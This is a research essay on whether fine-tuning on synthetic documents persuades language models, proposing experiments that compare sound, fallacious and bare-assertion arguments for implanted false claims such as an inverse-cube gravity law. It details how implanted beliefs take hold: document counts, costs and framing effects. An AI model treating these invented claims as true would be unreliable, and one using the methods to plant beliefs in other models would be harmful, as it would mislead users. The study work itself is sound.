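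But this can't easily explain why the longest warning notices did so little. Those notices also summarised the false universe context, which should have made the documents easier to predict, yet the plausible claims still took hold. Perhaps the notices made the claims harder for the model to predict, since they described the claims as false without telling the model to assert them. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train on the same chats with the false facts in the system prompt but no instruction to pretend. If the claims still failed to take hold, the role would not be the cause.

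Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that the surrounding text can nearly eliminate an update's effect on belief, even when the model is trained to assert the claim throughout. An argument is part of that surrounding text, so a very bad one might lead a model to treat the document as satire or the work of a crank. The model would then learn what such documents say about gravity without changing its answers to physics questions.

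We do something similar when we read a novel narrated by a fool, and it is a reasonable way to avoid being misled. If the model attributed the text to a fool because the premises didn't support the conclusion, it would be responding to reasons, but if it did so because of spelling mistakes or too many exclamation marks, it would be responding to style. The warning notices show that a model doesn't always attribute a text to a fool when it has grounds to.

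### Judging an argument while learning its words

A language model is trained to predict the words of an argument whether the argument is good or bad, much as a court stenographer records a barrister's words even if she thinks they are absurd. Noticing that an argument is bad may help the model predict the next word, because bad arguments tend to continue badly. So the model might well compute, somewhere in its activations, that the argument is bad, but this doesn't yet give us a reason to think that the weight update will be smaller.

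Models differ in how far they act on such judgements, even when the text is in the prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied the source's stated reliability. As the stated reliability rose from 20 to 90 per cent, a Gemma model's rate of deferring to the wrong answer rose from 1.3 to 58.6 per cent, while a Qwen model's rate stayed between 26 and 28 per cent. A judgement about a source can therefore directly change a model's answer to a prompt, but to have an effect through training it would have to change the weights.

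It could do this because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. Suppose a model's log odds for the inverse cube law are a + by, where y is an activation that measures how bad the preceding argument seems. During training, each step changes the two weights by

Δa = η(1 − q), Δb = η(1 − q)y

Let a start at −4 and b at 0, so belief starts at about 2 per cent. Training continues until the log odds reach +4, and the model then gives the law a probability of 98 per cent whenever it appears in the documents. Later, someone asks about gravity without offering any argument, so y is 0 and only a matters.

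| Value of y during training | Final a | Final b | Belief when asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sign of a bad argument) | 4.0 | 0 | 98% |
| 0.1 (a faint sign) | 3.9 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 1 (a strong sign) | 0 | 4.0 | 50% |

When y is 1, half of what the model learns goes into b, where it amounts to "people who argue badly say the law is an inverse cube". When y is 0.1, only about 1 per cent of the change goes into b. The model could then represent the bad argument clearly enough for a probe to detect, and perhaps to report it when asked, while still learning the law almost as firmly as before. In every row, the model gives the law a probability of 98 per cent in the documents, so its training loss on that claim wouldn't reveal the difference. The random tags produced a similar result.

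The order of the text also matters. If a document states the inverse cube law in its first sentence and argues for it afterwards, the model predicts that sentence before it reaches the argument, so the gradient from that sentence can't depend on the argument's quality. A judgement of the argument could affect only what the model learns from later mentions of the law. If such judgements shape updates, the difference between the effects of good and bad arguments should be larger when documents put the argument first.

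A researcher could look for an effect on the update before doing any fine-tuning. She would compute the gradients for well-argued and badly argued documents that support the same claim, and the gradient for a question about the claim that contains no argument. If the gradients of the well-argued documents were more closely aligned with the question's gradient, a training step on those documents should increase the model's belief in the claim more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made this measurement for their tags. It would show that the documents had different effects, but the cause could be something other than a judgement of the arguments, such as vocabulary.

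An experiment that changed the model's judgement of an argument without changing the text would give better evidence. The researcher would find a direction in the model's activations that separates good arguments from bad ones on many subjects, including fallacies in polished prose and sound arguments in clumsy prose. She would then fine-tune two copies of the model on the same badly argued documents, suppressing that direction in one of them throughout training. Since suppressing activations can damage a model in other ways, she would check that both copies learned to predict the documents equally well.

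If the copy without the judgement believed the claim more firmly, the judgement must have weakened the update, which would be good evidence that the model's assessment of an argument affects what it learns from it. If both copies believed the claim equally firmly, the model may have recognised the argument as bad and learned its conclusion anyway.

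## What experiment would run the test directly?

A researcher can run the argument-quality test without looking inside the model by training copies of it on corpora that differ only in the quality of their arguments. The hard part is keeping the corpora the same in every other way.

### Three versions of every document

The experiment crosses three levels of argument quality with two levels of prior plausibility. In the sound version of a corpus, the documents give reasons that would support the claim if their evidence were real. (Logicians also require a sound argument to have true premises, but the evidence for an implanted falsehood has to be invented.) In the fallacious version, the reasons would not support the claim even if every premise were true. In the bare-assertion version, the documents state the claim and give no reasons.

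| Version | Cakes bake best at 450°F | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A food scientist bakes 300 cakes at five temperatures, and blind tasters prefer the ones from 450°F | A physicist doubles the distance between two weights, and the pull falls to an eighth |
| Fallacious | She bakes all 300 cakes at 450°F, and blind tasters like them | He doubles the distance, and the pull falls |
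| Bare assertion | She states the temperature and describes how her department ran a sale of 300 cakes | He states the law and describes how he built his apparatus |

The fallacious cake experiment tests 450°F without comparing it with another temperature, and the results of the fallacious gravity experiment fit an inverse square law just as well as the law they are meant to support. Both experiments use the same scientist and almost the same wording as their non-fallacious versions.

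The researcher might choose 12 claims that the model finds fairly plausible before fine-tuning and 12 that it finds very implausible, based on the probability it assigns to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Each claim gets all three versions, so she always compares arguments for the same claim. Training a separate model on each version of each claim takes 72 runs.

To make the versions, a researcher could use the method of Slocum and colleagues, who had Claude change one feature of a finished document and keep the rest the same. Rewriting can itself leave traces in the text, so Claude should also rephrase the sound documents without changing their arguments.

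Sutradhar and Roger generated their documents from a grid of 18 document types, six registers, three lengths (110, 280 and 520 words) and four ways of treating the claim, from elaborating on it to mentioning it in passing. An experimenter could match the versions in type, register and length by filling the same slots in this grid for each one. She would have to drop the passing mentions, which leave no room for an argument. Matching register matters because Sutradhar and Roger's models acted on false facts more often when the facts came in a narrative style.

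The sound and fallacious documents should also give the same number of reasons. If the sound ones gave five and the fallacious ones two, a difference in their effects might only reflect the count. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to convince GPT-4o that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists is Thai. Many superficially plausible arguments worked better than appeals to experts at Oxford and Cambridge.

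Each corpus should also draw on a fixed list of, say, eight reasons, so that the fallacious documents agree with one another as much as the sound ones do. Otherwise the fallacious documents might do worse only because their fallacies vary more, as random errors did in Krestnikov's experiments. Every document should put its argument before the claim, so that the argument can affect what the model learns from the claim.

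### Checking that the arguments differ

If the fallacies are too subtle, or the supposedly sound arguments have flaws, the experiment will find no effect because the two kinds of document differ too little in quality. So before any training, people who don't know the purpose of the study should grade the arguments in a random sample of documents.

Raters should judge how far the reasons, if true, support the conclusion, not how convincing they find the document, because the survey by Wachsmuth and colleagues describes studies in which facts about the audience often had more influence on whether an argument persuaded than its language did. A stricter check adapts another idea from the survey, that a sufficient argument lets a reader infer its conclusion. The researcher deletes the conclusion from each document and asks readers what follows. Readers of the sound cake report should be able to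 infer that 450°F is the best temperature, while readers of the fallacious one should say that the evidence isn't enough to tell.

Hundreds of thousands of documents are too many for people to grade, so a language model can grade them instead. It should come from a different family than the model that wrote the documents and the model in training, and it should receive the documents in random order without labels. To check its grades, the researcher can first test it on arguments that people have already graded. The IBM Argument Quality Ranking dataset, which Kaur (2025) used in *Echoes of Agreement*, has 30,497 crowd-written arguments on 71 debatable propositions, with labels for quality and stance. Agreement with those labels would be encouraging, but a grader that ranks debating points well could still miss a badly designed experiment.

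She also needs to check that the versions don't differ in other ways. A simple classifier given only word counts should do little better than chance at separating sound documents from fallacious ones. Raters should grade how credible each document's author seems, because Petty and colleagues' students thought the author more qualified when the arguments were better. She may not be able to remove that difference, but she can report its size.

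### How many documents to use

Suppose a model's belief in a claim starts at 1 per cent, and a certain amount of training adds 4 to the claim's log odds if the documents are fallacious and 5 if they are sound. Belief ends at 36 per cent in the copy trained on fallacious documents and 60 per cent in the copy trained on sound ones. With four times as much training, the additions might be 16 and 20, and belief would exceed 99.9 per cent in both copies. The sound documents would still add a quarter more to the log odds than the fallacious ones, but no questionnaire could detect the difference.

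The comparison therefore belongs between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, where belief typically emerged in Slocum and colleagues' runs, rather than at the usual 40,000. The researcher could save each model after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 documents and measure belief each time, which gives a curve for each version. The least plausible claims take more training, so they may need more than 10,000 documents.

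The range also depends on how strongly each document changes the model. Slocum and colleagues normally used LoRA matrices of rank 64. The rank limits how complicated the change to the weights can be. At rank 1, a single pass through 40,000 documents implanted claims much less well, though ten passes restored strong belief. A small pilot with the chosen model and settings would show where its curve is steepest.

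The experiment would be inexpensive by the standards of the field. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 for 40,000 documents. At that rate, 10,000 documents for each of the 72 runs would cost about $1,440, excluding training.

### What to measure

The simplest way to measure belief is to ask the model an open question, such as what temperature a cake needs. A second model can grade the answer without being told whether the claim is true, as Sutradhar and Roger's judge did. The side-by-side comparison of the true and false worlds is worth adding because belief measured that way reached its ceiling more slowly.

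The researcher should also give the models tasks to test their behaviour, because what a model says and what it does can change by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and its behaviour in 40.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9 per cent of cases and its behaviour in 40.0 per cent.

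Robustness should be measured separately, because copies that give the same first answers can differ in how well those answers survive push-back. Sutradhar and Roger reported surviving beliefs as a share of all attempts, including those where the model had never asserted the claim, so their figure combines how often a model believes the claim with how firmly it does. To separate the two, the researcher could compare copies at points in training where their first answers assert the claim equally often, even if one copy needed more documents to get there.

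An ordinary debate also favours the copy that learned from sound documents, since it can cite a proper experiment. So she should include a challenge in which the user reports that the food scientist has admitted to inventing the results. If a copy believes the claim because of that experiment, its belief should fall. The news should have less effect on a copy that learned from bare assertions, because those included no experiment.

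### Giving the model the same arguments to read

Each set of documents should also go into the prompt of a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on them, followed by the same questions. This reading control shows whether the model responds to the quality of these arguments when they are in its prompt. If it does, and training on the same documents produces no gap, we would know that the model is sensitive to argument quality but that training doesn't use this sensitivity.

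Several recent studies show that arguments in a prompt can change a model's answers, but few show that good arguments change them more than bad ones. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, wrote 132 one-sentence arguments on 30 controversial topics. Llama 3.3 70B, the model most used in work on SDF, said "yes" to the side the arguments supported on 10 per cent of topics without the arguments and on 43 per cent when given them as a block of text. With arguments from other topics, the figure was about 7 per cent, so the model wasn't just agreeing with whatever came before the question. But a model could reject an argument about the wrong topic without being able to recognise a fallacy.

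Kaur's study comes closest to varying argument quality. She asked four models to rate political statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), alone or with an argument attached, and averaged ten runs with different wordings. Mistral's average was −0.28 without an argument, 0.79 with supporting arguments and −0.58 with opposing ones. Other models responded less sensibly. DeepSeek-R1 hardly reacted to supporting arguments, and Llama 3.2 moved towards agreement, from −0.31 to 0.07, when given arguments against the statements. Kaur repeated the experiments with the IBM dataset and reports that an argument's strength influenced how often models moved in its direction, but she gives no figures for this effect, so we can't use the result to predict the size of the gap.

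Models also seem to respond more to the presence of reasoning than to its merit. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then replied with a conflicting answer from another model. The reply contained the other model's full reasoning, about half the sentences of that reasoning, or only its answer. Models accepted the conflicting answer more readily when it came with detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong. They also accepted casual remarks more readily than formal critiques, even when the remarks offered little or no justification, and they accepted a reply more often when a user gave it as a follow-up than when they compared the two answers side by side. The reading control should therefore present the documents as neutral reading matter, because the model may agree out of deference if a user argues for them in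 conversation.

A model's prior beliefs matter in prompts too. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, report that Llama 3.1 70B adopted false answers 60.8 per cent of the time when an adversary argued for them over several rounds. Just asking the model whether it was sure cut its accuracy on trivia from 73 to 40 per cent. They then trained it to accept good corrections and resist bad ones, which lowered its adoption of false answers to 22.7 per cent and stopped the drop in accuracy when it was asked if it was sure. After this training, whether the model switched depended on how probable it found its own answer and the alternative, not on how confident the other speaker sounded. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but a model could do it without weighing the arguments at all, so the reading control also needs both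 levels of plausibility.

The effects of reading a lot of text are harder to attribute to arguments. Geng and colleagues gave six models up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, then asked for their views on 51 political issues. The shift in stated beliefs ranged from 6.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2 per cent for Grok 4. To find out what caused the shifts, the researchers masked the sentences most relevant to each question. On a selection of conservative texts and topics where Grok 4's shift was 90 per cent, masking the 200 most relevant sentences left it at 90 per cent. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts caused most of the shift. They identified relevant sentences by similarity of meaning, which could have missed some of the arguments, but the result suggests that a model can adopt an author's view without using the author's reasons for it.

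For conservative texts, the shifts also tended to grow as models read more, from 5,000 tokens up to 80,000. The researcher should therefore try several amounts of text in the reading control, perhaps from one document up to a hundred.

She should also use more than one model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade in conversation. But SDF worked as well or better on larger models. If both findings hold for the same claims, the difference between the effects of reading and training changes with model size, and a result from one small model would be weak evidence about the strongest ones.

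### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows three simple hypotheses about fine-tuning and how strongly each predicts the model will believe a claim after training. All the numbers are invented, including the starting probabilities of 20 per cent for plausible claims and 1 per cent for implausible ones. On the blind-push hypothesis, training adds 3 to the log odds whatever the documents argue. On the surface-cue hypothesis, it adds 4 for anything that looks like an argument and 2 for a bare assertion. If the model responds to reasons, training adds 4 for a sound argument and 2 otherwise.

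| Hypothesis | Prior plausibility | Sound | Fallacious | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind push | High | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Blind push | Low | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Surface cues | High | 93% | 93% | 65% |
| Surface cues | Low | 36% | 36% | 7% |
| Response to reasons | High | 93% | 65% | 65% |
| Response to reasons | Low | 36% | 7% | 7% |

Every hypothesis predicts that plausible claims will end up ahead, so that difference can't decide between them. The test depends on comparing sound documents with fallacious ones. The surface-cue and reasons hypotheses both predict a gap of 28 or 29 points between sound documents and bare assertions, so a researcher who made only that comparison might conclude that the model had been persuaded when it had only responded to the presence of an argument.

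Real results will probably be messier. A model could respond partly to cues and partly to reasons, which would put the fallacious documents somewhere in the middle. The fallacious documents could even do worse than bare assertions, because a reader who sees a weak case may suspect that nobody has a stronger one. Weak arguments also backfired with some of Petty and colleagues' students.

### How large a difference would matter

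Any two corpora will produce slightly different models, so the researcher needs to know how much belief varies by chance. She can generate a second sound corpus for some of the claims, train another model on it, and measure how much belief differs between the two models trained on sound documents. A difference between models trained on sound and fallacious documents means little unless it is clearly larger than that.

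The number of claims also limits how small a gap the experiment can detect. If the gap varies across claims with a standard deviation of 15 points (a guess), the average over 24 claims has a standard error of 15/√24 ≈ 3.1 points. An average gap near zero would then rule out a true gap of more than about 6 points, or about 9 points for the 12 implausible claims alone.

A gap can be real and still offer little protection against a developer with bad arguments. Suppose it takes 8,000 fallacious documents to produce the same belief as 4,000 sound ones. The test would show a large gap at 4,000 documents, but the developer could close it by generating another 4,000 for about $8. The gap would matter much more if belief levelled off lower with the fallacious documents however long training went on, or if the model abandoned their claims when challenged. So it is more informative to report how many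 extra badly argued documents make up for the missing reasons, and whether any number does, than to report the gap at a single corpus size.

The effect of argument quality in training can also be compared with its effect in the reading control. If sound arguments beat fallacious ones by 40 points when the model reads them but by only 3 points when it trains on them, the model's sensitivity to reasons almost disappears in training, even if the 3-point difference is statistically significant.

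### If the model can't tell the arguments apart

If training produces no gap, the researcher should check whether the untrained model can recognize a good argument before she blames the training. She should show it pairs of sound and fallacious documents and ask which is better argued. She should also have it grade documents one at a time, which is harder and closer to the conditions of training.

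If the model picks the sound document nearly every time, and the sound documents also move it more in the reading control, then a null result from fine-tuning is strong evidence that fine-tuning bypasses an ability the model has. If it picks the sound document but the reading control shows no gap, then the model can grade arguments, but their quality doesn't affect what it says is true, and the problem isn't specific to fine-tuning.

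If the model's choices are no better than chance, the update still fails the test, but the failure is very weak evidence about fine-tuning. Even a reasonable person who can't read Greek will be equally unmoved by good and bad arguments in Greek. The researcher would have to repeat the experiment with a more capable model or cruder fallacies.

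## Could an update pass the test without persuading, or persuade and fail it?

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only whether an update passes the test. Passing is meant to be a necessary condition for persuasion, so an update that passed without persuading the model would show that the test has to be combined with other evidence. An update that persuaded the model but failed would be a more serious problem for the test, because it would show that the condition isn't necessary.

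### Good arguments that never reach the model

Developers often filter documents before training on them, as Sutradhar and Roger did for coherence and relevance. Suppose a filter meant to discard badly argued documents keeps 9,000 of 10,000 well-argued documents but only 1,000 of 10,000 badly argued ones. In training, each document kept then adds 0.0005 to the claim's log odds, whatever the document argues. If belief starts at 10 per cent, the well-argued set raises it to 91 per cent and the badly argued set to 15 per cent.

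Worse arguments would have made this update much weaker, but only because more of them would have been filtered out before training. The model played no part in telling good arguments from bad, and the filtering doesn't make it any better at judging the arguments it is trained on.

The best reply is to compare only the documents the model is trained on. The formal version of the test already requires both runs to use the same amount of text, so we would train on 9,000 documents of each kind, and the gap would disappear.

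The case is harder to judge if the model selects its own training data. A developer could have the model grade every document, then train it only on those whose arguments it judged to be good. This is like a man reading a pile of essays, picking out the convincing ones, and asking a hypnotist to fix their conclusions in his mind. If anything persuaded him, it was the reading, and the hypnotist only made the result last. Likewise, the model would respond to arguments only when grading the documents, not when being trained on them.

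### Signs of a good argument

A model could also respond to something that merely accompanies good arguments. Experiments on implicit meta-learning suggest that a model can learn more from text with a random tag once that tag has consistently marked reliable text. If a supplier put such a tag on its best-argued documents, the update could pass the test even if the model ignored every argument. This is easy to rule out by putting the same tag on both corpora.

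Technical vocabulary is harder to deal with. Suppose a model learns more from any document that mentions a control group. The phrase is a sign of a good experiment, but a control group also helps make an experiment good. A researcher could keep the phrase and spoil the control group itself. The food scientist would still report a control group, but its cakes would also have been baked at 450°F. If the model learned just as much from this document, it would be responding to the phrase.

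Relying on a sign of good evidence without understanding it is still somewhat different from trusting a random tag. Many students learn to look for a control group years before they can explain why it matters, and experiments can arguably persuade them in the meantime.

### The skilful sophist

A prosecutor tells a jury that the defendant's blood matches a stain at the scene and that only one person in 10,000 would match. He concludes that the chance the blood is someone else's is only one in 10,000. But in a city of a million people, about 100 would match, so if the match is the only evidence, the chance that the stain is the defendant's is about 1 per cent. The jurors miss the error and convict. If the prosecutor had argued only that the defendant had shifty eyes, they would have acquitted.

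The jurors responded to a difference between two arguments, but they greatly overestimated the one that moved them. I think it is more natural to say that the prosecutor persuaded them, since they considered his reasoning and made a mistake. But we could also say that they passed the test without being open to real persuasion.

Their verdict doesn't provide the protection that makes persuasion worth caring about. A developer skilled in sophistry might persuade a model of almost anything, and a pass wouldn't reveal the sophistry unless the weaker corpus contained fallacies as polished as the sound arguments.

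### Taking someone's word for it

A woman asks her pharmacist whether she can take two medicines together. The pharmacist says no without giving a reason, and the woman believes her. There is no argument to weaken, and if the pharmacist had given a poor one, the woman might have believed her just as firmly.

One reply is that the pharmacist told her something but didn't persuade her. Another is that the pharmacist's word is itself a reason, so the test should count it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes an experiment in which the source and the argument interacted. People read either facts and figures or anonymous opinions about an invented energy drink called FIZZ. This came either from an independent consumer watchdog or from a circular email sent by "excitingnews@wowee.com".

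Bayes' theorem predicts such an interaction. Suppose a reliable source would report strong evidence with probability 0.9 if the drink works and 0.1 if it doesn't, and weak evidence with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. An unreliable source would make either report with probability 0.5 whether or not the drink works. The table shows how likely a reader should think it is that the drink works after reading each report, if she starts at 50 per cent.

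| Evidence | Watchdog (90% likely to be reliable) | Email (10% likely to be reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 86% | 54% |
| Weak | 59% | 51% |

The quality of the evidence makes a 27-point difference when it comes from the watchdog and a 3-point difference when it comes from the email. So a reader who distrusts a source can reasonably come close to failing the argument-quality test, but she also hardly changes her mind. Distrust therefore can't justify an update that is large regardless of argument quality.

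An update could fail the test and still be persuasion if it rests on complete trust in the source, as it does for the woman at the pharmacy. If trust explains the update, removing the source's credibility should weaken it. When Slocum and colleagues removed every affiliation and mark of credibility from their documents, belief was no lower, so trust in the apparent authors doesn't seem to explain why SDF works.

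### One decisive reason, and a weak reader

A man is about to buy a house, and his sister gives him eight reasons not to. One is that a surveyor found the foundations sinking, and this alone changes his mind. She persuaded him, but he would have pulled out even if her other seven reasons had been weak.

A fair test has to spoil the reason that persuaded the model. The researcher usually won't know which one that was, and spoiling them one at a time can miss it. If the house also floods every winter, for example, either fact would be enough without the other. The test therefore has to spoil every reason, and with eight reasons, only one of the 255 ways to spoil at least one does that. If one good reason is left in the fallacious corpus by accident, it could still persuade the model, and a persuasive update could then fail the test.

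Another man reads that nine out of ten people who took a certain tablet got over their colds within a fortnight. He thinks about it carefully and concludes that the tablets work. He doesn't notice that most people get over a cold in a fortnight anyway, and a report of a proper trial would have convinced him just as much. It seems unfair to conclude from his poor grasp of statistics that he wasn't persuaded.

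However, he would probably have rejected an argument that the tablets work because they are green. He would pass the test if the weaker corpus contained that argument. If he would have accepted it too, along with anything else presented as an argument, it is much harder to see what the original argument contributed. A failure on one pair of corpora may therefore show only that the difference in quality was too subtle for the reader.

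### A backup that never acts

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. He imagined that Jones is about to make a decision. Black wants Jones to decide a particular way but would prefer not to reveal his involvement. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is going to decide, and if Jones were about to choose differently, Black would intervene with a threat, a potion, or direct manipulation of Jones's brain.

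Jones does what Black wants for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have acted otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's plans played no role in what he did. Frankfurt adds that Nozick had earlier used a similar example in lectures.

In fine-tuning, the determined developer plays the same role as Black. He would keep adding documents until the model believed his claim, but if his arguments are good enough, he never has to add any.

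Keeping the amount of text fixed removes this backup, but ordinary training provides a similar one, because the words a model finds least likely produce the largest updates. If good arguments led a model to expect the claim early on, later repetitions would change it very little, whereas a model left doubtful by bad arguments would keep changing substantially until it expected the claim too. After 40,000 documents, the two models might be equally confident, even though the first was convinced by arguments and the second by repetition.

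Repetition always acts on the model to some degree, whereas Black may never intervene. Frankfurt has a closer case, in which Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones might act from terror and forget his own reasons, or he might act on his reasons even though the threat would have been enough to make him act. Frankfurt admits that it would be very difficult to know which had happened, or whether Jones had two motives that were each sufficient. Someone looking only at a fine-tuned model's final belief has the same difficulty.

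*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some early sign that Jones is going to decide differently, and Jones could at least have given that sign. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* accepts that responsibility is compatible with determinism, the view Frankfurt's stories are often used to defend, but rejects the stories as a bad argument for it.

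The flicker reply works quite well for the argument-quality test, whatever its merits in that debate. A researcher can measure the early sign, which is the model's belief before the backup has had time to act. If the model's belief after 1,000 documents would have been lower with bad arguments, the update passes the test at that point.

### Do people pass?

People given the same arguments sometimes pass the test and sometimes nearly fail it. In Petty and colleagues' study, among students who thought the exam was ten years away, changing the source moved opinion by about 0.71 units on average, while changing the quality of the arguments moved it by only about 0.34.

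Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement, although hearing it twice gives them no new reason to. In a typical experiment on this "illusory truth effect", people read some statements, then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) analysed the ratings of 567 people at intervals from no delay to a month. It found the effect at every interval, with an average rating of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

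In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can mean that weak results went unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements.

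The effect of repetition may extend to absurd claims. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found no effect for entirely implausible statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, tried again with five repetitions and a finer scale, from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). Their 232 participants rated highly implausible statements, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs, at an average of −43.57 when new and −41.21 when repeated.

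Lacassagne and colleagues discuss a model in which repetition increases belief in every statement by the same amount, but the increase is harder to detect when people are already sure. A similar effect in fine-tuning, increasing belief regardless of the claim, could explain why egregious claims implant less robustly.

In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested 296 people on conspiracy theories and false trivia that were equally plausible to begin with. On a six-point scale, repetition raised ratings from 2.83 to 2.91 for the conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for the trivia. These increases did not differ significantly in the main analysis, but a secondary analysis found a slightly larger effect for trivia.

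A person can be moved partly by repetition and still be moved further by a good argument than by a bad one, so these results don't show that people fail the argument-quality test. Repetition may also be a crude kind of evidence. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, note that relying on it may generally be reasonable, because people usually encounter a truth more often than any one of its false alternatives. Repetition becomes a bad guide to truth when someone controls what gets repeated, as a developer does in SDF.

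People can also resist repetition in ways that may not be available to a model in training. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of 0.47 when people had only read the statements the first time, but 0.10, which was not clearly different from zero, when they had also judged whether the statements were true. Next-token training seems more like only reading, since it never requires the model to judge whether a document is true. However, the benefit of judging first seems to fade after about two days.

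General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference. Cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, to −0.18, so people rated those statements as less true than new ones. With such cues, people seem to do better than the models that took in plausible claims from documents marked as fake. But the closest human equivalent to those markings may be a simple label on a false statement, and the five results for such labels showed no reliable reversal.

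Repetition affects people much less than SDF affects models, but people in these studies also see far fewer repetitions than a model trained on 40,000 documents about fast elephants. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising, with the largest increase at the second encounter.

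If an update must pass the test to count as persuasion, much of the influence that teachers, advertisers and friends have on people isn't persuasion. We could accept this and say that the Carnegie commission's name influenced the students without persuading them. But we would then be holding models to a standard that people often fail to meet, and failing the test would no longer show that fine-tuning differs from ordinary conversation. Alternatively, we could treat persuasion as a matter of degree.

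### What the repairs cost

Frankfurt replaced the principle he attacked with a narrower one, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. We could narrow the argument-quality test in the same way, so that an update would not count as persuasion if the model acquired its belief only through a process that would have worked as well with bad arguments. This gives the right answer when a backup never acts, and it distinguishes a model convinced by arguments from one that acquired its belief through repetition.

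But it gives up the test's main advantage, which is that a researcher can run it without knowing what happens inside the model. Two final belief scores would no longer be enough. She would need belief curves from early in training, or an experiment that suppressed the model's judgement of arguments. The word "only" also makes the condition very weak, because it would not rule out an update to which arguments contributed 1 per cent.

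We could also repair the test by requiring sensitivity to the actual quality of arguments, not just their apparent quality. This would deal with polish, random tags and sophistry. But no reader could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, because two arguments that seem exactly alike to her will affect her in the same way, even if one contains a fallacy. The most we can ask is that she respond to the features that make an argument good, such as whether an experiment compared one temperature with another.

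Even this milder version would disqualify the jurors and the man with the cold tablets. It also needs a standard of quality that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, persuasion researchers often rely on pretests instead, as Petty and colleagues did. Much of the evidence that people respond to good arguments is therefore about arguments that people like.

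A researcher could instead use several levels of argument quality, as Fischer and Ravizza's moderate view suggests, and repeat the comparison on several topics. The weak reader would then get credit for rejecting the green tablets.

One drawback is that testing five levels of quality on ten topics would take 50 training runs. Another is that the result would apply to the training process in general, whereas the original question was about a particular update. A gullible man may still, on one occasion, accept a conclusion because he followed a good argument for it. His record on other topics makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

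If persuasion comes in degrees, we could report the share of an update that depends on argument quality:

S = [E(D) − E(D*)] / E(D)

S is 30/80, or about 38 per cent, in the earlier example where good arguments raised belief in the inverse cube law by 80 points and bad ones by 50. A blind push has an S of zero. Among the students who heard from the Carnegie commission, S was about 26 per cent when the exam was ten years away, although the difference between the effects of strong and weak arguments wasn't statistically significant. When the exam might come the following year, S was about 124 per cent, because the weak arguments backfired.

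This measure lets us compare models with people without first deciding who counts as persuaded, but its value depends on the units. In the earlier example where fallacious documents added 4 to a claim's log odds and sound ones added 5, S is 20 per cent in log odds and about 41 per cent in points of belief. With four times as much training, S is still 20 per cent in log odds but almost zero in points. Log odds are therefore the better choice, though a researcher can't estimate them well when a model gives the same answer nearly every time.

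A scale also requires someone to choose a cut-off before reaching a verdict. This may not matter much, since we can call people bald without agreeing on a number of hairs. It would matter more if an average combined very different cases. For example, Lacassagne and colleagues found a small average rise in how true people rated repeated statements, but only 53 per cent of people rated them as truer. Another 19 per cent showed no difference, and 28 per cent rated them as less true.

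A model with an average S of 30 per cent might give arguments a little weight on every topic, or it might weigh them fully on three topics in ten and ignore them on the rest. A developer who had trained it on essays about honesty would need to know whether honesty was one of the topics on which it weighs arguments fully.

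## Does the test carry over from facts to values?

A developer who trains a model on essays about honesty wants the model to be honest, not just to hold correct opinions about honesty. But almost all the evidence on implanted beliefs concerns factual claims, such as the best temperature for baking a cake. Slocum and colleagues did not study normative beliefs, which are about what is good or what someone ought to do, but they note that safety work may need to implant these too.

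The argument-quality test applies to values without any change, but a researcher would find it harder to judge which arguments are good and whether the model holds the value.

### Grading a moral argument

Raters can grade the report on the 300 cakes by supposing that the experiment took place and asking whether it would show that 450°F is best. It is harder to grade the argument that buying battery eggs is wrong because hens in battery cages can't spread their wings. That argument needs a further premise, such as that the hens' discomfort matters more than the price of eggs, and raters will probably think the argument is good only if they accept the premise. Telling everyone to suppose that the premise is true doesn't help, because any argument would pass if raters supposed a premise that guaranteed its conclusion.

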